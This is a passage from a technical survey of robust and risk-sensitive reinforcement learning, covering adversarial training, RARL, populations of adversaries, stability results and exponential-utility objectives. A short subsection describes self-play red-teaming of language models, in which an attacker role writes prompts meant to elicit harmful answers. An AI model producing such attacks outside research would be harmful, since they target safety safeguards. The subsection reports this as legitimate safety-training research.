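where p determines how the errors in separate readings add up. With p = ∞, every reading may be off by ε. With p = 2, the square root of the sum of the squared errors may not exceed ε. The half-cheetah has 17 readings, so the first limit allows a total error about four times as large as the second for the same ε.

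If an adversary is too strong at the start of training, its budget can begin small and grow. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on a rising series of budgets, ε₁ ≤ ε₂ ≤ … ≤ ε_budget, and moves to the next only after the agent has made enough progress. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) similarly strengthens attacks on drones' observations during training. A gradual increase gives the agent time to learn, but it doesn't help if the final budget makes the task impossible.

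Another remedy is to limit how often the adversary acts. In Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic version, α = 0.1 means that the adversary has a one-in-ten chance of controlling each step, independent of the other steps, so it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling any particular three steps in a row. A fixed number of attacks per run would be harsher because the adversary could save them for the worst moment.

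A designer can also replace the hard limit with a penalty. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* penalizes the adversary more the further its distribution of false observations departs from a reference distribution. The adversary can still make large distortions, but they are worthwhile only where they do a lot of damage.

### Attacks that keep the task achievable

All of these limits treat the whole environment alike, although the same push may be harmless in an open field and fatal on a narrow bridge. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, sets the limit by what the agent can still achieve. An attack is permissible at state s and action a if

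Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + c × ( Q_nominal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) )

Each Q is the mean return of the best policy for one of three conditions: the attack in question, the worst attack in the full set, and no attack. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between the worst-attack and no-attack returns that must remain achievable. If a state is worth 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst one, c = 0.6 requires an attack to leave a return of at least 68 achievable. The adversary can then attack hard in the field but must hold back on the bridge if there is no other way across.

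Nobody can compute these best policies for a large problem, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the current policy and a network that predicts its return under attacks of different sizes. At each step, the method checks 40 sizes, each three quarters of the previous one, and sets the limit at the largest that keeps the predicted return above the threshold. It then draws the attack's size at random, with a 1% chance of exceeding the limit and an average of a little over a fifth of it.

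The experiments attacked the half-cheetah's observations. Training ran for 20 million steps without attacks and then 30 million with them, on three random seeds. Policies trained with a fixed attack size did well when tested at about that size and worse at others. Drawing the size uniformly at random during training protected against a wider range of sizes. The best reward-preserving policy, with c = 0.6, a nominal attack limit of 0.3 and occasional attacks of up to 0.5, did better than the uniformly trained policies both with and without attacks. Some fixed-size policies still did slightly better than it at the size they had trained for. The results are promising but come from only one robot and three seeds, and the method's version for attacks on the dynamics has not yet been tested with deep learning.

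### Keeping the adversary realistic

A task may be achievable and still be nothing like the real one. This matters in driving, where an adversary in full control of another car could simply ram the car in training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which first appeared in March 2026, presents a method called ADV-0 that keeps the adversary close to ordinary traffic. A model trained on recorded traffic gives each possible path y of the other car a probability P_traffic(y). The ideal adversary changes these probabilities to

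P_adv(y) ∝ P_traffic(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ)

where J(y) is the return of the driving policy when the other car takes path y. Paths that hurt the policy become more likely, but a path that never occurs in traffic keeps a probability of zero. This formula is the solution when the adversary pays a penalty of τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between its own traffic and the model's.

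Suppose 1% of drivers cut in sharply, and this lowers the policy's return by 10 points compared with any other behaviour. At τ = 5 the adversary cuts in about 7% of the time, at τ = 2 about 60%, and at τ = 1 almost always. In the experiments, which used a different scale of returns, τ = 0.1 worked best. With τ close to zero, the adversary always chose the worst path it had found and the policy learned less, while τ = 5 was little better than random variation.

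Driving policies crashed less after training with ADV-0 than after training against the most damaging adversary, which was designed by hand. The hand-designed adversary made a trained policy crash in about 70% of scenes, compared with 41% for ADV-0. But policies trained against the hand-designed adversary later crashed in 28.7% of test scenes, compared with 24.0% for those trained with ADV-0 and 32.0% for those trained only on replays of recorded traffic. These figures are averages over six learning algorithms, with five seeds each, and five kinds of test traffic. ADV-0 also reduced crashes in ordinary replayed traffic, from 20.9% to 15.9%. Because its adversary targets the whole return, not just collisions, it also uncovered other failures, such as cars that stall at junctions.

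ADV-0's lower bound on performance in real traffic is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and an average KL divergence of 0.01, it subtracts 14 times the largest possible value from the performance against the adversary, so it guarantees nothing. A more useful test replayed dangerous scenes from real driving logs in the simulator, with other cars that could react. The near-miss rate was 89.5% for policies trained on replays and 63.5% for those trained with ADV-0.

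## Training the policy and its adversary together

The policy and its adversary both have to learn, and each one's progress changes the problem the other faces. Pinto and colleagues handled this by letting only one of them learn at a time, in a method they called robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). Much of the later work builds on RARL or tries to fix its flaws.

### Taking turns

RARL starts with two neural networks with random weights, one for the policy and one for the adversary. It then repeats four steps:

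1. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both players acting, and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Improve the policy on these records with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Collect new runs and repeat for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the policy and train the adversary in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. Go back to step 1, and continue until the two policies stop changing or the training budget runs out.

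A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so each phase is an ordinary MDP that any standard algorithm can handle. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update may change the policy. More recently, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* used the same alternating scheme with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler algorithm with a similar limit.

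The 2017 experiments covered five simulated bodies. Besides the hopper, walker and half-cheetah there was a pole balanced on a cart, which the adversary pushed at the pole's centre, and a three-link swimmer, which it also pushed at the centre. For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, each from a different random seed. The best policy of each kind had these mean returns, with standard deviations, when they tested it without any disturbance:

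| | Pole on cart | Half-cheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO alone | 1,000 ± 0 | 5,093 ± 44 | 358 ± 2.4 | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 5,418 ± 87 |
| RARL | 1,000 ± 0 | 5,444 ± 97 | 354 ± 1.5 | 3,590 ± 7.4 | 5,854 ± 159 |

In undisturbed conditions, the best of 50 RARL policies gained 7% on the half-cheetah and 8% on the walker, and was about level elsewhere. Any gain without disturbances is surprising, but the best of 50 policies is a poor guide to a typical one. The average over all 50 seeds was higher for RARL on all four of the harder tasks. On the hopper, its results also varied much less from seed to seed.

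The RARL paper tested robustness by changing the mass of the torso (or pole) after training, then the friction, and then both together. The RARL policies lost less reward than the TRPO policies when the mass changed, and the TRPO policies' rewards fell sharply when the friction was reduced. With both changed, the RARL policies earned more reward for most combinations on the hopper and half-cheetah. They also did better when a new adversary was trained against each frozen policy, which is less surprising because they had been trained against similar adversaries.

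The adversaries learned some subtle attacks. When the cart was moving quickly with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up further or drop it. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, since the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

### Going round in circles

Updating both players at the same moment would be simpler than taking turns, but it can drive them away from the equilibrium. In a very small game, the policy picks a number x, the adversary picks a number y, and the policy pays a cost of xy. The Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose each player takes a step of size 0.1 in the direction that helps it most:

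x_new = x − 0.1y

y_new = y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding the two lines gives

x_new² + y_new² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by about 0.5% per step. After 1,000 steps it is about 145 times (1.01^500) its starting value. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), simultaneous updates diverge in games of this type at any step size. A smaller step only slows the spiral. The distance grows by about 37% per lap with a step of 0.1 and by about 3% with a step of 0.01.

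If the adversary instead updates after the policy, using x_new, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant. Players who start at x = 1 and y = 0 then circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, staying within 3% of their initial distance of 1, and never reach it. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which studies image generators trained against a critic, proves both results. It also shows that under alternating updates, the average of all positions visited approaches the equilibrium, at a distance proportional to 1 / (step size × number of steps). *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of the same order when the players must also keep their choices within a set, provided the equilibrium lies in the set's interior.

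Averaging is harder to use with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights does not generally produce a network that behaves like a mixture of their policies. RARL also trains each player for much longer than one small step before switching to the other. In the extreme, each phase finds the exact best reply to the frozen opponent. If x and y must lie between −1 and 1, the policy answers y = 1 with x = −1, the adversary answers that with y = −1, the policy moves to x = 1, the adversary returns to y = 1, and the cycle starts again. Each phase improves the result for the player that is learning. But if training stops just after the policy's turn, the policy is optimal only against the current adversary, and the adversary's next reply gives it the worst possible result.

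### Overfitting to one adversary

The same weakness appears in simulated robots. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary creates wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's force at each step does not help much, because the gusts cancel out over time. The robot needs to prepare for a strong, steady wind that may come from either side, and one adversary of the usual kind cannot represent that.

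Their remedy is to train against several adversaries with different random starting weights. At the start of each run, the program picks one adversary at random. The policy learns from every run, while each adversary learns only from its own. If the policy begins to specialise against one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness. The method has no explicit reward for diversity and relies on the random starting weights and the noise in training to make the adversaries differ.

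Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs to test whether training with a single adversary left policies exploitable. Policies trained with one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against adversaries from other seeds, although all the adversaries had the same budget. Policies trained with three adversaries scored well against nearly all the adversaries. A policy's return at the end of training against its own adversary is therefore a poor measure of robustness. For this reason, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), which adds a risk term to adversarial training, reports its final scores against a new adversary trained on the frozen policy.

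They then tested the policies on eight variants of each robot with altered friction on different body parts. The adversaries in training could change only the policy's actions, by up to a quarter of the policy's own maximum, so these were conditions that they probably could not have imitated. The figures are mean returns over ten seeds:

| Trained with | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant (four-legged) |
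|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| one adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The population made a large difference on the hopper, a moderate one on the half-cheetah and almost none on the ant. On a separate set of variants, with different masses and overall friction, the hopper did slightly worse when trained with one adversary than with none. This contrasts with RARL's results, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues' careful choice of where the adversary pushes may explain the difference.

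Randomising mass and friction, with no adversary, gave the best results on two of the three robots. It failed on the third, the half-cheetah, because the training range included very slippery floors, and the policy specialised in those and did worse on the rest. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, randomisation became the most robust method on the half-cheetah too. So the advantage of training against a population of adversaries is that it doesn't require a well-chosen range.

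On the hopper, robustness rose up to three adversaries and then roughly declined, probably because the total number of runs was fixed, so each of eleven adversaries got only one eleventh of the practice. Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish this cause, and they also leave open why populations help. The policy may come closer to a randomised equilibrium, or a larger group may be more likely to contain one strong adversary. They report that extra adversaries added no running time, because a computer can process them together. However, *DiffFP* (2025) notes that population methods often need more computation and remain sensitive to how the adversaries are tuned.

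### When training destabilises the system

Training can continue when a policy performs badly against a new adversary, but it breaks down if the two players make the system itself unstable, because the states then grow without limit. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that RARL can cause this instability even in a linear-quadratic game, one of the simplest problems in control theory. In this game, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost is a weighted sum of their squares. The paper follows the usual convention in control engineering of minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward.

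In their smallest example the state is a single number x, which should stay near zero:

x_next = (2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15ℓ) × x

Here k is the strength of the policy's correction and ℓ the strength of the adversary's push. With neither, x would grow 2.7-fold at every step. The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. At each step the policy pays, and the adversary collects,

(1 + k² − 2.0736ℓ²) × x²

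As in the H-infinity game, the last term penalises the adversary for its effort. The equilibrium is at k ≈ 5.50 and ℓ ≈ 0.88.

Without an adversary, the system is stable at a starting value of k = 4.6, because the factor is 0.63 and x shrinks quickly. If the policy is frozen there while the adversary learns, the adversary drives the system into instability however small its learning steps are, because increasing ℓ keeps raising the total cost. For a starting state of 1, that cost is 36.7 at ℓ = 0, 51 at ℓ = 1 and 103 at ℓ = 2, and it goes to infinity as ℓ approaches 2.47, where the factor reaches 1.

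When training starts at k = 6.6, the adversary has a finite best reply at ℓ = −2.56, and the failure comes in the policy's turn instead. Against that fixed adversary, the cost per step becomes negative when k falls below about 3.5, because the penalty for the adversary's effort exceeds the other cost terms. A larger x then lowers the policy's cost, and the total cost falls without limit as k approaches 2.92, where the system again becomes unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar used 100 updates per turn in this case, which was enough to drive the policy toward that instability.

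Both failures suggest conditions for safe training. The starting policy has to be robustly stable: it must stabilise the system on its own, and the penalty must make it unprofitable for the adversary to destabilise it. For this example, the condition works out as

0.15² × (1 + k²) < 2.0736 × (1 − |2.7 − 0.45k|)²

which holds for k between about 4.95 and 6.66. Without an adversary, any k between 3.78 and 8.22 gives a stable system, so many policies that look safe fail the stricter test. For larger linear systems, engineers can check the condition with standard software, as an H-infinity norm below 1.

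The second condition is how the policy and adversary take turns updating. In Zhang, Hu and Başar's double-loop algorithm, the adversary trains until it finds its best reply, and then the policy takes one small step. They prove that if the starting policy is robustly stable and the step is small enough, every later policy is robustly stable too, and the policies converge to the equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N policy updates. In simulations from such a start, alternating one update each also worked, and they were surprised that simultaneous updates did too. Some intermediate schedules, with several adversary updates per policy update, failed. If the designer has only an ordinary stable policy, they suggest first adjusting it until its H-infinity norm is below 1. After this adjustment, the start at k = 4.6 led quickly to the equilibrium.

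These guarantees are for linear systems, and the examples used exact gradients, so training from noisy samples could be less stable. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang) proves that a nested algorithm can reach the equilibrium of a linear-quadratic game without knowing the system's equations. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) lets one player lead and the other reply, and proves convergence whichever player leads, if the starting pair of policies is suitable.

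Bu and colleagues also warn that a finite cost does not prove that the system is stable. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost rises to infinity as the system nears instability, so a learner that takes small enough steps stays among stable policies. In the game, the adversary's penalty can offset this rise. With k = 4.6 and ℓ ≈ 3.27 in the example above, the cost is zero at every step while x grows by 12% per step. A designer who watches only the training curve would miss this, so it is worth recording the states too.

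Neural network policies offer no such simple test, but the problem seems to carry over. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, it is easier to learn a powerful adversary than a stable controller for systems that are hard to stabilise, and too strong an adversary can even leave the policy less robust. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, weaken the adversary's incentive by having it maximise a ratio:

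(total cost to the policy) / (total squared size of the pushes)

An adversary that pushes 10% harder raises the denominator by 21%, so it gains only if the cost rises by more than 21%. Unlike a penalty, the ratio has no weight to tune, and for a given adversary the policy still learns in the same direction as before. On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the run, this method had the lowest cost of those compared at every level of force, including one beyond the training range. It also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses. On an easier single pendulum, its advantage was smaller. Lee and Lee say H-infinity control inspired the ratio, but they claim no formal guarantee because the ratio measures performance against the current adversary, which may not be the worst one.

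### Doing without a second learner

Training an adversary also requires more data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applied RARL's method of training the policy and adversary in turns to an adversary that falsifies observations. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, this takes twice the usual number of simulator steps. The latter paper avoids the extra steps by proving that, for a given policy, the best adversary's value function is the negative of the policy's own worst-case value function. A program that has learned either function can therefore work out the most damaging observation without training an adversary by trial and error.

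In an earlier approach, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, calculated which actions an attacker could provoke. Standard tools can bound a neural network's output over all inputs within a distance ε of the true one. Liang and colleagues then trained an extra network to estimate the return if the attacker always provoked the worst of these actions:

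Q_worst(s, a) = r + γ × min over a′ of Q_worst(s′, a′)

where a′ ranges over the actions that the attacker can provoke in the next state s′. On the simulated walker, they reported 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best alternating method, with about half the samples and half the running time. The walker trained by the alternating method had learned to hop on one leg, which they took as a sign that it had overfitted to its particular attacker. Theirs lowered its body.

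Adversarial importance sampling, or Advis, removes the extra network as well. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimate the return under attack from runs that the policy has already completed without one. The method has three steps:

1. For each recorded action, calculate how an attack could change its probability. If the action turned out better than average, use the lowest probability that a permitted false observation could give it, and otherwise the highest.
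2. Divide this by the probability the action had when the policy took it, and multiply these ratios along the run to get the run's weight.
3. Average weight × return over the runs, and train the policy to raise this estimate, or to reduce its distance from the ordinary return, along with the usual objective.

Suppose a policy takes a good action with reward 10 in 90% of one-step runs and a bad action with reward 0 in the rest. An attack could lower the 90% to 60%. In 100 runs recorded without the attack, each of the 90 good runs gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and each of the 10 bad runs gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted average return is 90 × (2/3) × 10 / 100 = 6, which equals the expected return under the attack, even though the attack was never run.

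Long runs are harder because the ratios multiply. Twenty good actions in a row would have a weight of about 0.0003, and five bad ones a weight of 1,024, so a few unusual runs would dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each run, raise the attack budget gradually and divide by the sum of the weights, which adds some bias but greatly reduces the noise. The result still only approximates the worst case, because the probabilities assigned to different actions may come from different false observations that no attacker could show at once.

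They compared Advis with five other defences, training each on three seeds for 2 million steps and attacking every policy with 2,328 learned attackers. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging one:

| Defence | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| Penalty on actions that change between nearby observations | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
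| Bound on the training loss under attack | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Alternating, adversary picks the observation | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Alternating, adversary picks an action to provoke | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Liang and colleagues' worst-case network | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |

Advis has the best worst-case performance on all three robots, but on the half-cheetah it is only 2% ahead of the next method, and on the walker the gap between the two leading methods is much smaller than their standard deviations of 1,463 and 1,286. Without disturbances, its return is more than a quarter below the best on the hopper and the walker. With similar batch sizes, it took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, compared with 2.1 and 3.9 times for the two alternating methods.

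Liang and colleagues' method did much worse in Andam and colleagues' tests than in its original ones. This may be partly because Andam and colleagues tested each defence on its own, without the smoothness penalty that earlier work often added, and partly because they searched much more widely for attackers. The alternating methods also did poorly, which fits the evidence from the adversary swaps that a policy can learn to resist the adversary it trained with and still be vulnerable to others.

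### Guarantees when the dynamics keep changing

Advis has no guarantee for continuous control. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for problems small enough to list every state and action, even when an opponent picks a new transition kernel for every run. The learner sees only the states it visits and the losses it incurs, not the kernels. They measure success by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

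Earlier algorithms had a regret of order √T + C after T runs, where C measures how much the kernels change. If they change substantially on every run, C can grow as fast as T, and the bound no longer shows that the learner improves. The new algorithm's regret is at most of order

√( (S × A)^K × T )

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states at each step, A the number of actions and K the number of steps per run. The average regret per run therefore falls towards zero, however the opponent chooses the kernels.

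The policy needs memory to achieve this. In one example, the opponent alternates between two kernels over five runs. The best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 0.4, while a policy that also uses earlier states can identify the current kernel and has a loss of 0. Like Advis, the algorithm reweights recorded runs, here to estimate how likely other policies would have been to produce them. It avoids estimating the kernels.

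The exponent K makes the guarantee impractical for long tasks. With ten states and four actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret bound falls below 0.1 after 6.4 million runs for a three-step task, but only after about 10^18 runs for a ten-step task. Wang, Ji and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Practical methods have to assume a weaker opponent, such as one that keeps the kernel fixed or has a limited budget.

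### Language models

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models in a similar two-player game, in which an attacker writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers and a defender tries to respond safely. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both roles in a zero-sum game, and a separate verifier scores the exchange. Training the two roles together produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The resulting models were also more robust across 14 safety benchmarks than models fine-tuned on a fixed set of attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that a zero-sum game is the wrong model because the two roles do not have exactly opposite goals, and that sharing one set of weights mixes up what each role learns.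 For example, an attacker that shares the defender's weights may refuse to write attacks, which leaves the defender with no attacks to train on.

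## Training with exponential utility

Adversarial training makes a policy cautious by changing what happens during a run. Exponential utility leaves the environment alone and changes the score, so that bad runs count for more than good ones. Training minimises

E[exp(−θR)]

where R is the return and θ the aversion to risk. The entropic risk measure from the delivery example,

ρ(R) = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θR)]

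ranks policies in the same order. It is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson maximised.

Papers use different signs for the risk parameter. Many use β = −θ, so a negative β means risk aversion. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) gives β the same sign as θ and notes that the field has no settled convention.

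### What the score penalises

For small θ, the entropic risk measure is roughly the mean minus a penalty on the variance. To derive this, let m be the mean of R and σ² its variance, and expand the exponential:

E[exp(−θR)] = 1 − θm + (θ²/2)(σ² + m²) − …

Since ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, the logarithm of this average is

−θm + (θ²/2)(σ² + m²) − (θ²/2)m² + … = −θm + (θ²/2)σ² + …

Dividing by −θ gives

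ρ(R) = m − (θ/2)σ² + terms of order θ² and higher

If R is normally distributed, the higher terms vanish and the approximation is exact. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. Route A, with its 5% failure rate, has a mean of 95 and a variance of 475. At θ = 0.001 the approximation matches the exact score, but at θ = 0.05 it gives 83.1 instead of 57.5.

Much of the difference comes from the next term, which depends on whether the unusual outcomes are losses or gains. A route that pays 90 with probability 0.95 and 190 otherwise has the same mean and variance as route A, but it scores 91.0 at θ = 0.05. Exponential utility therefore penalizes rare large losses much more than rare large gains, unlike a penalty on variance alone.

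As θ grows, the score approaches the worst possible return, however unlikely that return is. If a route returns zero with probability p and a positive amount otherwise, its score stays below ln(1/p)/θ, however large that amount is. With a 5% failure rate and θ = 0.05, the score stays below 59.9 even if a successful trip returns a million.

### Planning a finite run

The exponential of a sum is a product, so each step's reward can be separated from the rest of the run. For an undiscounted run of H steps, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use the Bellman equation

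V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/θ) ln Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θ V_{h+1}(s′)) }

where V_h(s) is the best entropic score from step h onward and V_{H+1} = 0. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Rewards already collected multiply the exponential for every option by the same factor, so they do not affect the choice. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Value Functions*, point out that the agent therefore has no need to remember them.

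The walking robot from the start, which earns 1 for a slow step and 2 for a fast one with a 10% risk of a fall, shows how this works. Take θ = 1 and no discounting. With one step left, the robot should walk fast, for a score of 2. With two steps left, a slow step scores 1 + 2 = 3 and a fast one scores

2 − ln( 0.9e^(−2) + 0.1 ) ≈ 3.51

so fast is still better. With three steps left, slow scores 4.51 and fast 4.06. However long the run, a fast step now can never score more than 2 + ln 10, or about 4.30, because of the 10% chance of a fall. The robot should therefore walk slowly until two steps remain. A risk-neutral robot would walk fast for the last seven.

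### Why discounting changes the policy over time

With discounting, the return is R₀ = r₀ + γR₁, where R₁ is the return from the next step onward. Write λ for the aversion to risk at the start of the run. Then

exp(−λR₀) = exp(−λr₀) × exp(−λγR₁)

The next step has the same form as the first, but with γλ in place of λ, so after t steps the effective risk aversion is λγ^t. With γ = 0.9 it falls to a tenth of its starting value in 22 steps, and with γ = 0.99 in about 229. This happens because discounting shrinks distant losses, and exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral for small gambles. The best policy may therefore avoid a risk today but take it later in the same state.

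*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to two older papers. Jaquette (1976) showed that some optimal policy eventually stops changing, although when it does so depends on quantities that are usually unknown. Chung and Sobel (1987) showed that the only inputs the policy needs are the current state and the time.

Thoppe and colleagues illustrate risk aversion with a small example in which γ = 0.9. In state s, the agent can choose "safe", which earns 0 and leaves it in s, or "risk", which earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a bad state. The bad state costs 10 at every step forever, so its value is −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100. For a risk-neutral agent that always takes the risk, the value of s satisfies

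v = 1 + 0.9 × ( 0.99v + 0.01 × (−100) )

which gives v ≈ 0.917. Playing safe once and then taking the risk is worth 0.9 × 0.917, or about 0.826. The risk-neutral agent therefore always chooses risk.

Now suppose the agent has λ = 1/9, or about 0.111. Under the recursion with its shrinking λ, the best policy plays safe for the first 38 steps and chooses risk from then on, when the effective λ has fallen to about 0.002. The switch hardly matters here, because at the start of the run this policy is worth only about 0.009 more than playing safe forever.

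### Porteus's fixed aversion to risk

A policy that changes with time is awkward to learn and store. In 1975 Porteus proposed a formulation that keeps the aversion to risk constant at every step. Thoppe and colleagues write θ = γλ and express it as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/θ) ln Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) exp( −θ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

This equation has exactly one solution, repeated application reduces the error by a factor of at least γ each time, and the best policy for it does not depend on time. In the example, λ = 1/9 corresponds to θ = 0.1. The solution assigns 0 to safe and

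1 − 9 × ln( 0.01 × e^10 + 0.99 × e^0 ) ≈ −47.59

to risk. The fall has a probability of only 1%, but e^10 is about 22,000, so the fall contributes 99.6% of the sum inside the logarithm. The agent always plays safe.

The original objective also gives −47.59 to an agent that takes the risk once, now, and then plays safe. The two objectives differ for later gambles, because Porteus's version still applies full risk aversion to a gamble at step 38.

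With this simplification, training no longer optimises the entropic score of the whole return. Thoppe and colleagues prove that for any policy that does not change with time, Porteus's recursion gives an upper bound on E[exp(−λR)], and that Porteus's policy has the lowest such bound. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality. Let Z = exp(−λR₁), where R₁ is the return from the next state onward. The true objective contains the average of Z^γ, while the recursion averages Z separately for each next state and then raises each average to the power γ. For γ below 1, the recursion's result is never smaller. In units of return, Porteus's value is therefore a lower bound on the policy's true entropic score.

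The policy with the best floor may still be a poor one. Thoppe and colleagues construct an example with λ = 1 in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions:

- Action a earns nothing at once and has a 50% chance of a reward of 4 at the next step.
- Action b earns 0.5 at once and has a 25% chance of the same reward of 4.

After either action, the agent faces the same choice again. With γ close to 1, one round of a is worth 2 on average and one round of b 1.5. But with full risk aversion, a round of a scores only about 0.68 and a round of b 0.78, so Porteus's policy always chooses b. Under the original objective, the effective λ shrinks during a long run, and a's higher mean matters more. For γ close enough to 1, always choosing a is better, and the ratio of its E[exp(−λR)] to that of always choosing b goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

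This qualifies a common justification for the recursion, that it is a good approximation when γ is close to 1. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) give this justification for a similar equation in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*. The equation is exact at γ = 1, but when γ is below 1, small errors at each step can add up over a long run. Thoppe and colleagues prove that the gap between the two optimal values shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ if rewards are never negative and every policy is certain to end in a state with no further rewards. A delivery or assembly task may meet these conditions, but a controller that runs indefinitely does not.

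If the designer has a model of the environment, another option is to keep the original objective and plan backwards from some step k, assuming a risk-neutral policy after it. Kumar and colleagues (2019) and Hau and colleagues (2023) developed such methods. These methods ignore the risk aversion remaining at step k, λγ^k, which is negligible if k is large enough. In the safe-or-risk example, a k of about 40 would be enough.

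### Learning from single transitions

Ordinary Q-learning needs no model because each observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. This fails for the equation above, where the average over next states is inside a logarithm. With only one observed next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

−(γ/θ) ln exp( −θV(s′) ) = γV(s′)

Averaging this over many transitions gives the ordinary risk-neutral update. For the risky action in the example, with V(s) = 0, the estimates average 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × (−100) = 0.1 instead of −47.59.

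The exponential form avoids this problem. If x(s, a) = exp(−λQ(s, a)), Porteus's equation becomes

x(s, a) = exp(−λr(s, a)) × Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [ min over a′ of x(s′, a′) ]^γ

Here the average is on the outside, so a single transition gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate. In the example, the estimate is about 0.9 for 99 transitions in 100 and about 19,700 for the other. If a learner tries the risky action 100 times, there is a 37% chance that no fall occurs, and the action will then look harmless.

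Thoppe and colleagues propose two learning rules for problems small enough that their values fit in a table. One keeps a running average of the exponential and moves Q more slowly toward the logarithm of that average. The other updates x directly, which takes less computation per step and requires only one sequence of step sizes. They prove that both converge to Porteus's solution with probability 1 if the learner keeps visiting every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. When the learner draws its states and actions independently, the error of the first rule shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n after n updates.

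### Keeping the numbers manageable

Neural networks add a numerical problem. They commonly use single-precision numbers, which range in magnitude from about 10^(−38) to 10^38, or about e^(−88) to e^88. With θ = 1, the exponential of a return of 100 falls outside this range. A risk-averse agent's exponential values shrink toward zero when rewards are positive and grow very large when rewards are negative.

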